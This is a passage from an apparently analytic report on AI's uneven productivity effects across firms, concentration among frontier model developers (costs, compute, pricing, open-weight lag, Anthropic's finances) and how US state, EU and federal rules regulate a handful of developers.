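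Official statistics avoid that problem, though they do not yet separate leading firms from the rest. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, compares the 2010s with the period from late 2022 to mid-2025. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent a year, but a small set of industries produced most of it. The industries with the smallest contributions, some of them negative, make up about 64 per cent of the economy and together added roughly nothing.

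AI explains little of this. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, by about 2 percentage points a year for each extra 10 points of adoption, but adoption explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in how much industries' contributions had changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information industry, which uses much more AI. The study compares industries, so it cannot show whether the best firms within an industry are pulling ahead of the others.

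Earlier forms of AI seem to have made some firms larger without making them more productive. Babina and co-authors used 535 million résumés and 180 million job postings to estimate how many AI specialists American firms employed. Over eight years, firms with one standard deviation more AI staff (a typical difference between firms) had about 20 per cent higher sales and 18 per cent higher employment. According to aleximas, their productivity did not rise. The firms grew by developing new products. Larger firms benefited most, and industries that invested in AI became more concentrated.

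Babina's data end in 2018, before generative AI, when firms had to hire specialists to build their own systems. But Baslandze and colleagues also found that gains were associated mostly with new products and better access to customers, and less with cutting costs. AI could therefore increase market concentration more than it widens the productivity gap between firms.

### Weaker workers often gain more

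The best evidence for narrowing comes from studies of individual workers. In a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, a large software firm gave an AI assistant to its 5,172 customer-support agents in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. As aleximas reports, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 to 15 per cent on average and by 30 to 35 per cent for less experienced agents. The most skilled agents gained almost nothing, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

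The assistant was good at finding patterns in past conversations that experienced agents know but rarely write down. In effect, it spread know-how from the best agents to the rest. If AI did the same between firms, it could counter the slow diffusion that many economists blame for the earlier divergence.

Noy and Zhang found a similar effect in writing. They gave 444 college-educated professionals tasks such as drafting a press release and randomly let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished faster, and graders who did not know who had used it rated their writing higher. The people who wrote worst without it improved most. A later experiment in Argentina, by Cruces and co-authors, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the difference shrank by about three-quarters,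 to 0.14. When the researchers took the assistant away, most of the original difference returned, so the narrowing came more from using the assistant than from learning.

Programmers are a partial exception. Several studies found that junior programmers gained more, but an internal Google experiment found larger effects for experienced ones.

The Kenyan experiment by Otis and co-authors is more troubling for the argument that AI narrows gaps, because it measured business performance. For five months, 640 small business owners had either a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. aleximas reports no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those doing badly did 8 to 10 per cent worse. If a strong business initially earned twice as much as a weak one, those changes would leave it earning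 about two and a half times as much.

A plausible explanation is that the tasks differed. A support agent receives a specific question, and the assistant suggests an answer that has worked before. The owner of a struggling shop has to decide what to ask, which advice fits the shop and how to act on it. A weak manager may follow bad advice or carry out good advice badly. Running a company is more like running the shop than answering support questions, so the Kenyan result deserves considerable weight here. But it comes from a single experiment on very small businesses, using a model that is now several generations old.

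### How both findings can be true

A firm's overall gain depends on how much AI improves each task and on how much of the firm's work it reaches:

overall gain = gain on the affected work × share of work affected.

In a hypothetical example, firm A has an output of 100 and firm B has an output of 50. A gains 15 per cent on 60 per cent of its work, so its output rises 9 per cent to 109. B has less skilled staff and gains 30 per cent where it uses AI, but it uses AI on only 10 per cent of its work, so its output rises 3 per cent to 51.5. The ratio of A's output to B's rises from 2.00 to 2.12, even though B gains more per task.

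If B used AI on 30 per cent of its work, it would also gain 9 per cent overall and the ratio would stay at 2.00. If it matched A's 60 per cent, its output would reach 59 and the ratio would fall to about 1.85.

In experiments like Noy and Zhang's, researchers choose the task and hand out the tool, so they measure the gain on the affected work. Outside experiments, firms decide whether and where to use AI, and those decisions can outweigh the advantage that weaker workers have. The adoption figures suggest that many small firms are in B's position or don't use AI at all.

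Even firms that use AI seem to use it for only a small share of their work. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of American firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and that firms using it in more functions tended to perform better. This is only a correlation, and some firms may be able to use AI widely because they already perform well.

But small firms do not necessarily use AI less once they have it. Baslandze and colleagues found that smaller firms spend slightly more per employee on AI than larger ones, and executives at many of the small firms that had spent nothing in 2025 planned to start in 2026. As models get cheaper, more firms like B will be able to afford wider use, so organisation is more likely than price to hold them back.

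### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

To use AI on more of its work, a firm usually has to reorganise, train its staff and clean up its data, which economists call complementary investments. An insurer that buys a model to handle claims gains little from it if its records are on paper and the same manager must still sign off every decision.

Evidence from several countries suggests that these investments matter. In a study of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024, Aldasoro and co-authors estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent on average. According to aleximas, each additional percentage point of spending on staff training added 5.9 points to that gain, and each additional point on software and data added 2.4. In Britain, Coyle and colleagues found that organisational capital, roughly a firm's management practices and ways of working,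 is more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that set targets well were more likely to adopt AI. This puts lagging firms at a disadvantage, because many of them lag as a result of bad management.

Complementary investments also distort productivity statistics, because accounts usually do not record a new procedure or a trained team as output. Measured productivity therefore falls while a firm reorganises and rises sharply once the new system is running. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that the level of American total factor productivity would be 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure if it counted the hidden investments that accompany software and computer hardware.

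The J-curve can make a temporary gap between firms look alarming. Suppose two identical firms each produce 100 units a year. Reorganising for AI lowers a firm's output by 10 units for one year and raises it to 120 afterwards. One firm reorganises in year 1 and the other waits until year 3.

| Year | Early firm | Late firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
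| 2 | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 120 | 90 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |

In year 1, the better-prepared firm looks worse. The measured gap is widest in year 3, while the late firm is doing what it needs to do to catch up, and the gap disappears in year 4.

It is unclear whether most firms are on such a curve. The gap between the gains executives perceive and those their revenue implies is consistent with one, and the implied gains they expect for 2026 roughly match the gains they reported for 2025. But the typical firm has not yet invested much. *AI, productivity, and work*, a later column by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues on the same survey, describes adoption as widespread but shallow, with most of the money going on subscriptions, services and training. A company that has only bought chatbot licences has not been through a costly reorganisation, so it has little reason to expect a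 surge later.

Large firms spend a larger share of their AI budgets on building their own systems, 31 per cent compared with 24 per cent at small firms. This resembles the earlier pattern that Bessen described, in which large companies gained from software they kept to themselves. The difference in shares is modest, but the median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, while the median small firm expected to spend $12,500.

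Adopting one new technology may also make some firms better at adopting the next. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of remote work and generative AI adoption, raises the possibility that this will lead to lasting productivity gaps between firms.

The evidence suggests the gap will widen in the next few years. Large firms are adopting AI faster, more productive firms are more likely to use it, and well-run firms can more easily make the investments that complement it. The case for a permanent gap is much weaker, since most of these facts would also hold if the slower firms were adopting AI later.

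### How to tell a temporary gap from a lasting one

The most useful data would follow the same firms for years and record when each one adopted AI. Researchers could then compare firms the same number of years after adoption. If firms that adopted in 2023 were 6 per cent more productive three years later, and firms that adopt in 2026 make the same gain by 2029, the later group was behind only because it adopted later. If the later group gains only 2 per cent, the early adopters had some advantage that adoption alone does not provide.

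Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes a way to do this with Canadian tax and employment records. The difficulty is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and good firms may choose it more often. Agyekum therefore starts from each firm's exposure, the extent to which its payroll went to occupations whose tasks generative AI can do. He measures it in 2019–2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the firm cannot have changed its workforce in response. The average effect of exposure on productivity is then

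effect of exposure = share of firms that adopt × average gain per adopter.

Dividing the difference in productivity gains between two groups of firms by the difference in their adoption rates gives the average gain of the extra adopters. Suppose 20 per cent of firms in a less exposed group adopt AI and the group's productivity rises by 1 per cent, while in a more exposed group 40 per cent adopt and productivity rises by 1.8 per cent. The extra 20 per cent of adopters produced the extra 0.8 per cent, so each gained 4 per cent on average. If a third, still more exposed group has 50 per cent adoption and a 2 per cent rise, its extra adopters gained only 2 per cent each (0.2 divided by 0.1). This decline would suggest that the firms with most to gain adopted first. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that exposure affects productivity only through AI use.

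Agyekum's other tests concern how much firms use AI and how long they have used it. If the benefit flattens out as use increases, a firm that generates eight times as many tokens as its rival may have only a small advantage. If the benefit levels off a few years after adoption, late adopters can catch up, but if it keeps compounding, they would fall further behind every year.

So far Agyekum has run the tests only on 20,000 simulated firms, so the study has no estimate for real ones. He built diminishing returns into the simulation, and his methods detected them. But one common check, which tests whether firms were already on different paths before ChatGPT, gave too many false alarms when he grouped the data into only about 40 industries.

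Turnover among the leaders also matters. If start-ups regularly replace them, the gap between the top and the rest could stay wide for a long time without any firm keeping its lead. OpenAI could show how many of January's heaviest users were still in the top tenth in June, and national statistical offices could do the same for the most productive firms in each industry. Those records need to include new companies, which surveys of existing firms miss. Bailey (2026) argues in *Who Benefits From AI?* that AI gives incumbents an advantage of scale but also makes it cheaper to start a business, and cites research that found a jump in AI-related start-ups in 2023.

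## How concentrated is the building of frontier models, and will it stay so?

Five American companies lead the building of frontier AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of AI start-ups' revenue. The number of companies at the frontier will probably stay small, because each generation of models costs far more to develop than the last. But the order at the top can change within a year, and other developers usually release models of similar ability a few months after the leaders do.

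### From chips to applications

AI products depend on a supply chain with four layers. Chip companies supply the processors, cloud companies rent them out in data centres, developers use them to train and run models, and application companies build products on those models.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use, and Google designs its own, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Smaller designers include AMD and Amazon, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equalled that of two million Nvidia H100 chips, double the previous quarter's total, yet demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. China's alternative is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data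 centre at Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud suppliers, according to its share prospectus. At least $389.9 billion of that goes to the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet) and to SpaceXAI, the AI business of xAI's owner, SpaceX. Anthropic therefore rents computing power from two of its competitors.

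Among model developers, sales are very concentrated. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* describes an analysis by The Information, a technology news site, of 34 AI start-ups with combined annual revenue of nearly $80 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI earn 89 per cent of it, and the other 32 earn about $9 billion. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, the two companies' share rose by 4.5 percentage points in six months. Even if they split their 89 per cent equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the group would be at least 2 × 44.5², or about 3,960, more than twice the level at which American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated. This figure overstates concentration in the market for models, because the analysis covers only start-ups, which excludes Google and Meta. The analysis also includes companies that mainly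 sell applications.

More companies can build a strong model than can sell one on a large scale. In *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek counted 14 companies whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. Fewer companies are at the frontier. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152, and models from Alibaba and Z.ai scored about 150. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

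The application layer is the least concentrated. Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition each have more than $500 million in revenue, and many smaller companies sell products built on other companies' models. Model developers are now moving into this layer too. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, with plug-ins for sales and finance. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that software companies' shares lost about a trillion dollars in value as investors guessed at the consequences.

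Heavy reliance on a few models also puts their users at risk. The first *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment published in January 2025, listed market concentration as a systemic risk because a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in many organisations at once. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* describes the second edition, published in February 2026, as the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This edition gives concentration less prominence. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by a digital-policy project, lists the edition's systemic risks as disruption to jobs and threats to human autonomy. The revenue figures suggest that the report's focus has changed, not that concentration has fallen.

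### Why costs favour a few developers

A developer pays to develop a model once, however many people then use it. If F is the cost of development, c the cost of serving one unit of use and q the number of units sold, then

average cost = F / q + c.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to serve. A developer that sells ten billion units of a million tokens has an average cost of $2 per unit. A rival with an equally good model that sells one billion units has an average cost of $11, so the larger developer can profit at a price that would make the smaller one lose money.

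In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Jai Vipra concluded from this cost structure that the market has features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can supply more cheaply than several. They also found economies of scope, meaning that one company can make models for several uses more cheaply than several specialists can.

Anthropic's accounts fit the formula well. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had $16.28 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. That is about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue for serving and 60 cents for development. Revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving had risen by only 135 per cent, which implies that serving took almost 90 cents of each dollar in the first half of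 2025.

However, a developer has to keep paying to train new models to stay at the frontier. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a later version of Korinek and Vipra's study, gives an estimate of $650 million for training Google's Gemini model and says that the cost of training the most advanced models was doubling every six months. Spending has grown at roughly that pace. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

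This recurring cost limits how many developers can survive. Without investors to cover their losses,

number of developers ≤ (industry revenue − cost of serving) / yearly cost of staying at the frontier.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on models, serving them costs $20 billion, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion. At most four developers can break even. If the market doubles and the cost of staying at the frontier does not change, eight can break even. If each developer responds to the bigger market by doubling its spending on training, the limit is still four. A growing market therefore does not necessarily bring in more developers.

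### Scarce inputs and feedback loops

Korinek identifies computing power, data and talent as the main bottlenecks for new entrants. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and existing developers compete fiercely to hire them. Free text on the internet is running out, and many publishers now refuse access. Economic Policy cites an estimate that 79 per cent of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. Companies such as Google and Meta can fall back on large private stores of data.

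Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A rich newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest. But the leaders' share is growing, and suppliers that have promised capacity years in advance have less to offer others.

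Feedback loops could add to the leaders' advantage. A better model attracts more users, whose conversations provide data that can improve the next model, and customers used to one system may not want to switch. Korinek also describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its best model to speed up research on the next one and so pulls further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals without this.

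Recent sales suggest that leading AI companies have so far gained little protection from learning from their users or from customers' reluctance to switch. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* cites figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and the payments company Ramp. Over a year, Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24 to 40 per cent while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27. Among software developers who pay to use models in their own programs, OpenAI had 95 per cent of spending in July 2025, and Anthropic has about 80 per cent now. The exact shares should be treated with caution because the figures are second-hand and Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. But OpenAI would probably have kept far more of its early lead if user data and habit were as powerful as they are on social networks.

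Concentration can stay fairly steady even when companies change rank. In these figures, the two companies changed places, but their combined share of business spending fell only modestly, from 74 per cent to 67.

### Prices are falling fast

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold drop in a year.

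In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology remove it.

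Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that put the yearly decline at 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Benchmarks also leave out much of what a customer pays for, such as the time staff spend checking the work.

Nils Lehr also objected, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, that developers might be selling below cost, in which case prices would have to rise once investors lost patience. At Anthropic, at least, customers now pay several times what it costs to serve them. It is less clear whether Anthropic's prices also cover the cost of research.

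Falling prices do not necessarily bring in more competitors. Two companies with identical products can compete as fiercely on price as twenty. Each undercuts the other until the price reaches the cost of serving one more customer, a result known as Bertrand competition. Korinek thought the AI market of 2024 resembled this, with leading developers barely covering their running costs. But prices that cover only running costs don't cover the cost of training. Some developers will therefore probably leave, or each will try to stay ahead with a model its rivals can't yet match. Both outcomes favour rich companies.

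### Open-weight models and distillation

Open-weight models give customers an alternative to proprietary ones, because any company with the right hardware can run one without paying its developer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag by finding the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

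The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until a better open-weight model arrives. Earlier releases were behind by similar amounts, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's index put the average at four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. But researchers who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, whose copies of an open model may perform worse than the original, so the private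 results may exaggerate the gap. Developers may also hold stronger models than they have released, in which case all these estimates are too low.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models, open or closed, trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

Distillation helps developers behind the frontier keep up. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which lets it copy some of the results of expensive research cheaply. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations are distilling American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to offset American limits on chip sales. According to Reuters, this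 could make the limits less effective.

It is hard to tell how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation, because they also do their own research. A developer can only distil a model that somebody else has already built and made available, so distillation can shorten the lag but is a poor way to take the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese developers' lag may grow to as much as nine months under tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

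Open-weight models put less pressure on the leaders than a lag of three or four months suggests. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier developers keep making a given level of ability cheaper. At the initial rate of decline that Roodman and Bye measured, the same ability costs about a quarter as much after four months, and an open-weight model that arrives then has to compete with that lower price. But open-weight competition may be one reason the leaders cut their prices.

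### Capability, sales and profit

A developer can lead in capability without leading in sales, and can lead in both without making much profit. On Raschka's measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most capable public model in early December 2026. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in revenue, largely because of its coding tools, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead mostly to its early focus on business customers, a commercial choice rather than a technical one. It also warns that the lead may not last, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

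Profit followed a different path from revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these figures from the company's updated filing:

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
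| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The expenses also include $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less informative, because most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Anthropic's business looks modestly profitable before unusual charges, but its margin shrank while its sales grew by 47 per cent.

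OpenAI's position appears weaker than Anthropic's. The Decoder reports that the two companies together spend over $30 billion a year more than they take in, mostly on training. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. If Anthropic's cash flow is positive, most of the shortfall is OpenAI's.

A large share of sales can also disappear quickly. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue and had promised to pay cloud suppliers at least $475 billion. By November its total commitments were about $895 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

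### Who captures the value?

So far, companies that supply computing power have received most of what customers pay for models. Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on serving and research in the first half of 2026, or 74 cents of each dollar of revenue. Some developers also share revenue with cloud companies. Anthropic does so with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030.

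Customers gain when the price of a model's work falls below what the work is worth to them. Suppose an insurer would pay up to $5 to have a model check a claim, and the price falls from $2 to 10 cents. The insurer's gain per claim rises from $3 to $4.90. The developer earns $1.90 less per claim, so its revenue falls unless the insurer checks many more claims. Anthropic already faces this kind of price pressure. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million from its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers used its models much more.

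Investors disagree about which companies will capture most of the value from AI, and reports conflict about Sequoia Capital's view. According to The Decoder, investors such as Sequoia believe that model developers hold most of the value. MediaPost reports that Sequoia expects the opposite, quoting its prediction that "Tools people actually use will win" while models become interchangeable commodities. The direct quotation is better evidence of Sequoia's view, but the prediction has not yet come true, since the two largest developers' share of start-up revenue has been rising.

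If competition continues, customers should eventually receive most of the value, as happened with many cheap technologies. So far, though, the firms described earlier have seen only small gains, and developers still charge a premium for work that only the newest models can do. A developer that also sells applications can keep more of the value. Korinek and Vipra worry that a developer integrated in this way could favour its own products over those of companies that depend on its model.

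### When few developers remain few

The number of frontier developers will stay small as long as the cost of keeping up grows about as fast as the money available to pay for it. Over the past year, Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold while its computing costs grew about fourfold, which should leave room for more competitors. But its revenue growth has slowed to 47 per cent a quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year, which is close to the growth in its costs. If revenue growth slows further while training costs keep quadrupling each year, some current developers will have to merge, find a richer owner or stop competing at the frontier.

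Customers would also have to keep paying for the newest models. For many tasks, such as sorting invoices, improvement beyond a certain level of ability hardly matters, and cheap or open-weight models can take over that work within months. For tasks like writing complex software, a slightly better model may save enough time to justify a much higher price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that no developer can keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. If enough demand moves to work that older models do well, the premium for frontier models will shrink, leaving less money for the next training run.

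Scarce computing power protects the leading developers only while demand is high. Their long-term contracts for computing capacity shut out newcomers now, but a developer that overestimated its sales would still have to pay for what it had reserved. If it failed, there would be fewer developers at first, but newcomers could then rent a great deal of freed capacity cheaply.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could matter more than any of this, because it could turn a lead of three months into one of several years. Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how strong it is. The loop would favour the leaders most if they kept their best models to themselves, because rivals could not then distil them. But a developer that sells no access to its best model gives up the revenue that pays for the next one. If developers keep selling access to their best models soon after building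 them, followers can use those models to speed up their own research too.

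## Are safety requirements easier to impose when there are few developers?

Safety requirements for frontier developers are easier to design when they apply to only about five companies, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have taken this into account in writing their rules. Yet in early December 2026, no federal law required American frontier developers to meet a safety standard. Instead, the Trump administration had obtained promises from developers and, in a few cases, used powers that Congress created for other purposes to restrict releases.

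### Why a few targets are cheaper to regulate

A regulator can write detailed rules, such as which tests every developer must run, and check each company against them, or it can ask each company to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, and have experts judge the argument. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

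Which method is cheaper depends largely on the number of firms. If a rule book costs R to write and c per firm to check, and a safety case costs C per firm to review, then N firms cost R + cN under the rule book and CN under case-by-case review. Reviewing cases is cheaper when

N < R / (C − c).

Suppose writing a rule book costs $50 million and checking compliance costs $1 million per developer, while reviewing each developer's safety case costs $6 million. The two methods cost the same with ten developers. With five, review costs $30 million and the rule book $55 million. With forty, review costs $240 million and the rule book $90 million. Fast technical progress also favours review, because a rule book on model testing would soon be out of date and the regulator would have to pay for a new one.

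A law also has to define who must obey it, which is easier when the companies concerned are few and unusually large. The policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating companies instead of models, with spending on AI research as a possible test of which companies to cover. Such a test would easily distinguish a company that spends billions of dollars on research from a start-up.

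When there are few developers, lawmakers can promise everyone else that the rules won't apply to them. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made this case for a federal bill whose duties applied to developers that spent heavily on research. In *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the same bill for focusing on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier".

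The small number of developers also affects who can assess models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework in which private assessors would examine models before release. It suggests that, with roughly five developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. But it warns that the requirement would be only as strong as the staffing of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would have to keep pace with every release.

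### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish its safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident.

This leaves developers to set many of the standards. If a company promises to delay a model until an outside laboratory has tested it and then releases it early, it has broken the law, but the same release may be legal if the company never made the promise.

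Before California passed SB 53, it tried a tougher bill. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, a 2024 bill called SB 1047 would have made companies liable if their models caused serious harm. Technology companies strongly opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but he then commissioned an expert report that shaped SB 53. The state Senate backed SB 53 by 37 votes to none (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Both bills covered much the same few companies, so the number of companies can't explain why one failed and the other passed. SB 1047 probably failed because its obligations were heavier.

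New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same thresholds as SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

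The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for developers. Once a general-purpose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold, the provider must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The tests must include attempts to break the model's safeguards. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

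| Law | Main threshold | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; over $500 million revenue for heavier duties | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 | 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

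None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, though the European Commission can restrict a model that breaks the European rules. The US federal government has no frontier AI law, but it imposes something closer to a permission requirement on American developers.

### Does a developer need federal approval to release a model?

The law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but since June 2026 the Trump administration has in practice decided when some of the most capable models come out and who may use them.

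Early that month, Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for examining the national security risks of advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. The order described participation as voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Officials were already worried about Anthropic's Mythos models, which are very good at finding flaws in software.

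The Commerce Department used export controls, a legal power designed to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the controls on the company's response to concerns about Fable 5.

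On 26 June, about two weeks after the ban, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, as the administration had requested. But it said such a process should not become the long-term default.

ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carries a July CNBC report in which two people familiar with the matter said officials were choosing which companies could use new models, while a White House official denied that the government provides approvals. These accounts could both be accurate, because officials can choose a model's first customers, and so prevent the developer from selling it to anyone else, without formally approving its release.

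By late July a final version of the framework was close, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered because the government had not published the framework. On 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

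American companies with the best models seem to need the administration's consent to release them, at least where officials see a risk of cyberattacks. No published standard defines how safe a model must be to get that consent. The arrangement is also fragile. If a company refused to cooperate, officials would have to rely on export controls, which concern foreign users, to stop a release inside the United States, and a court might not accept that. This administration or the next could also drop the practice without asking Congress.

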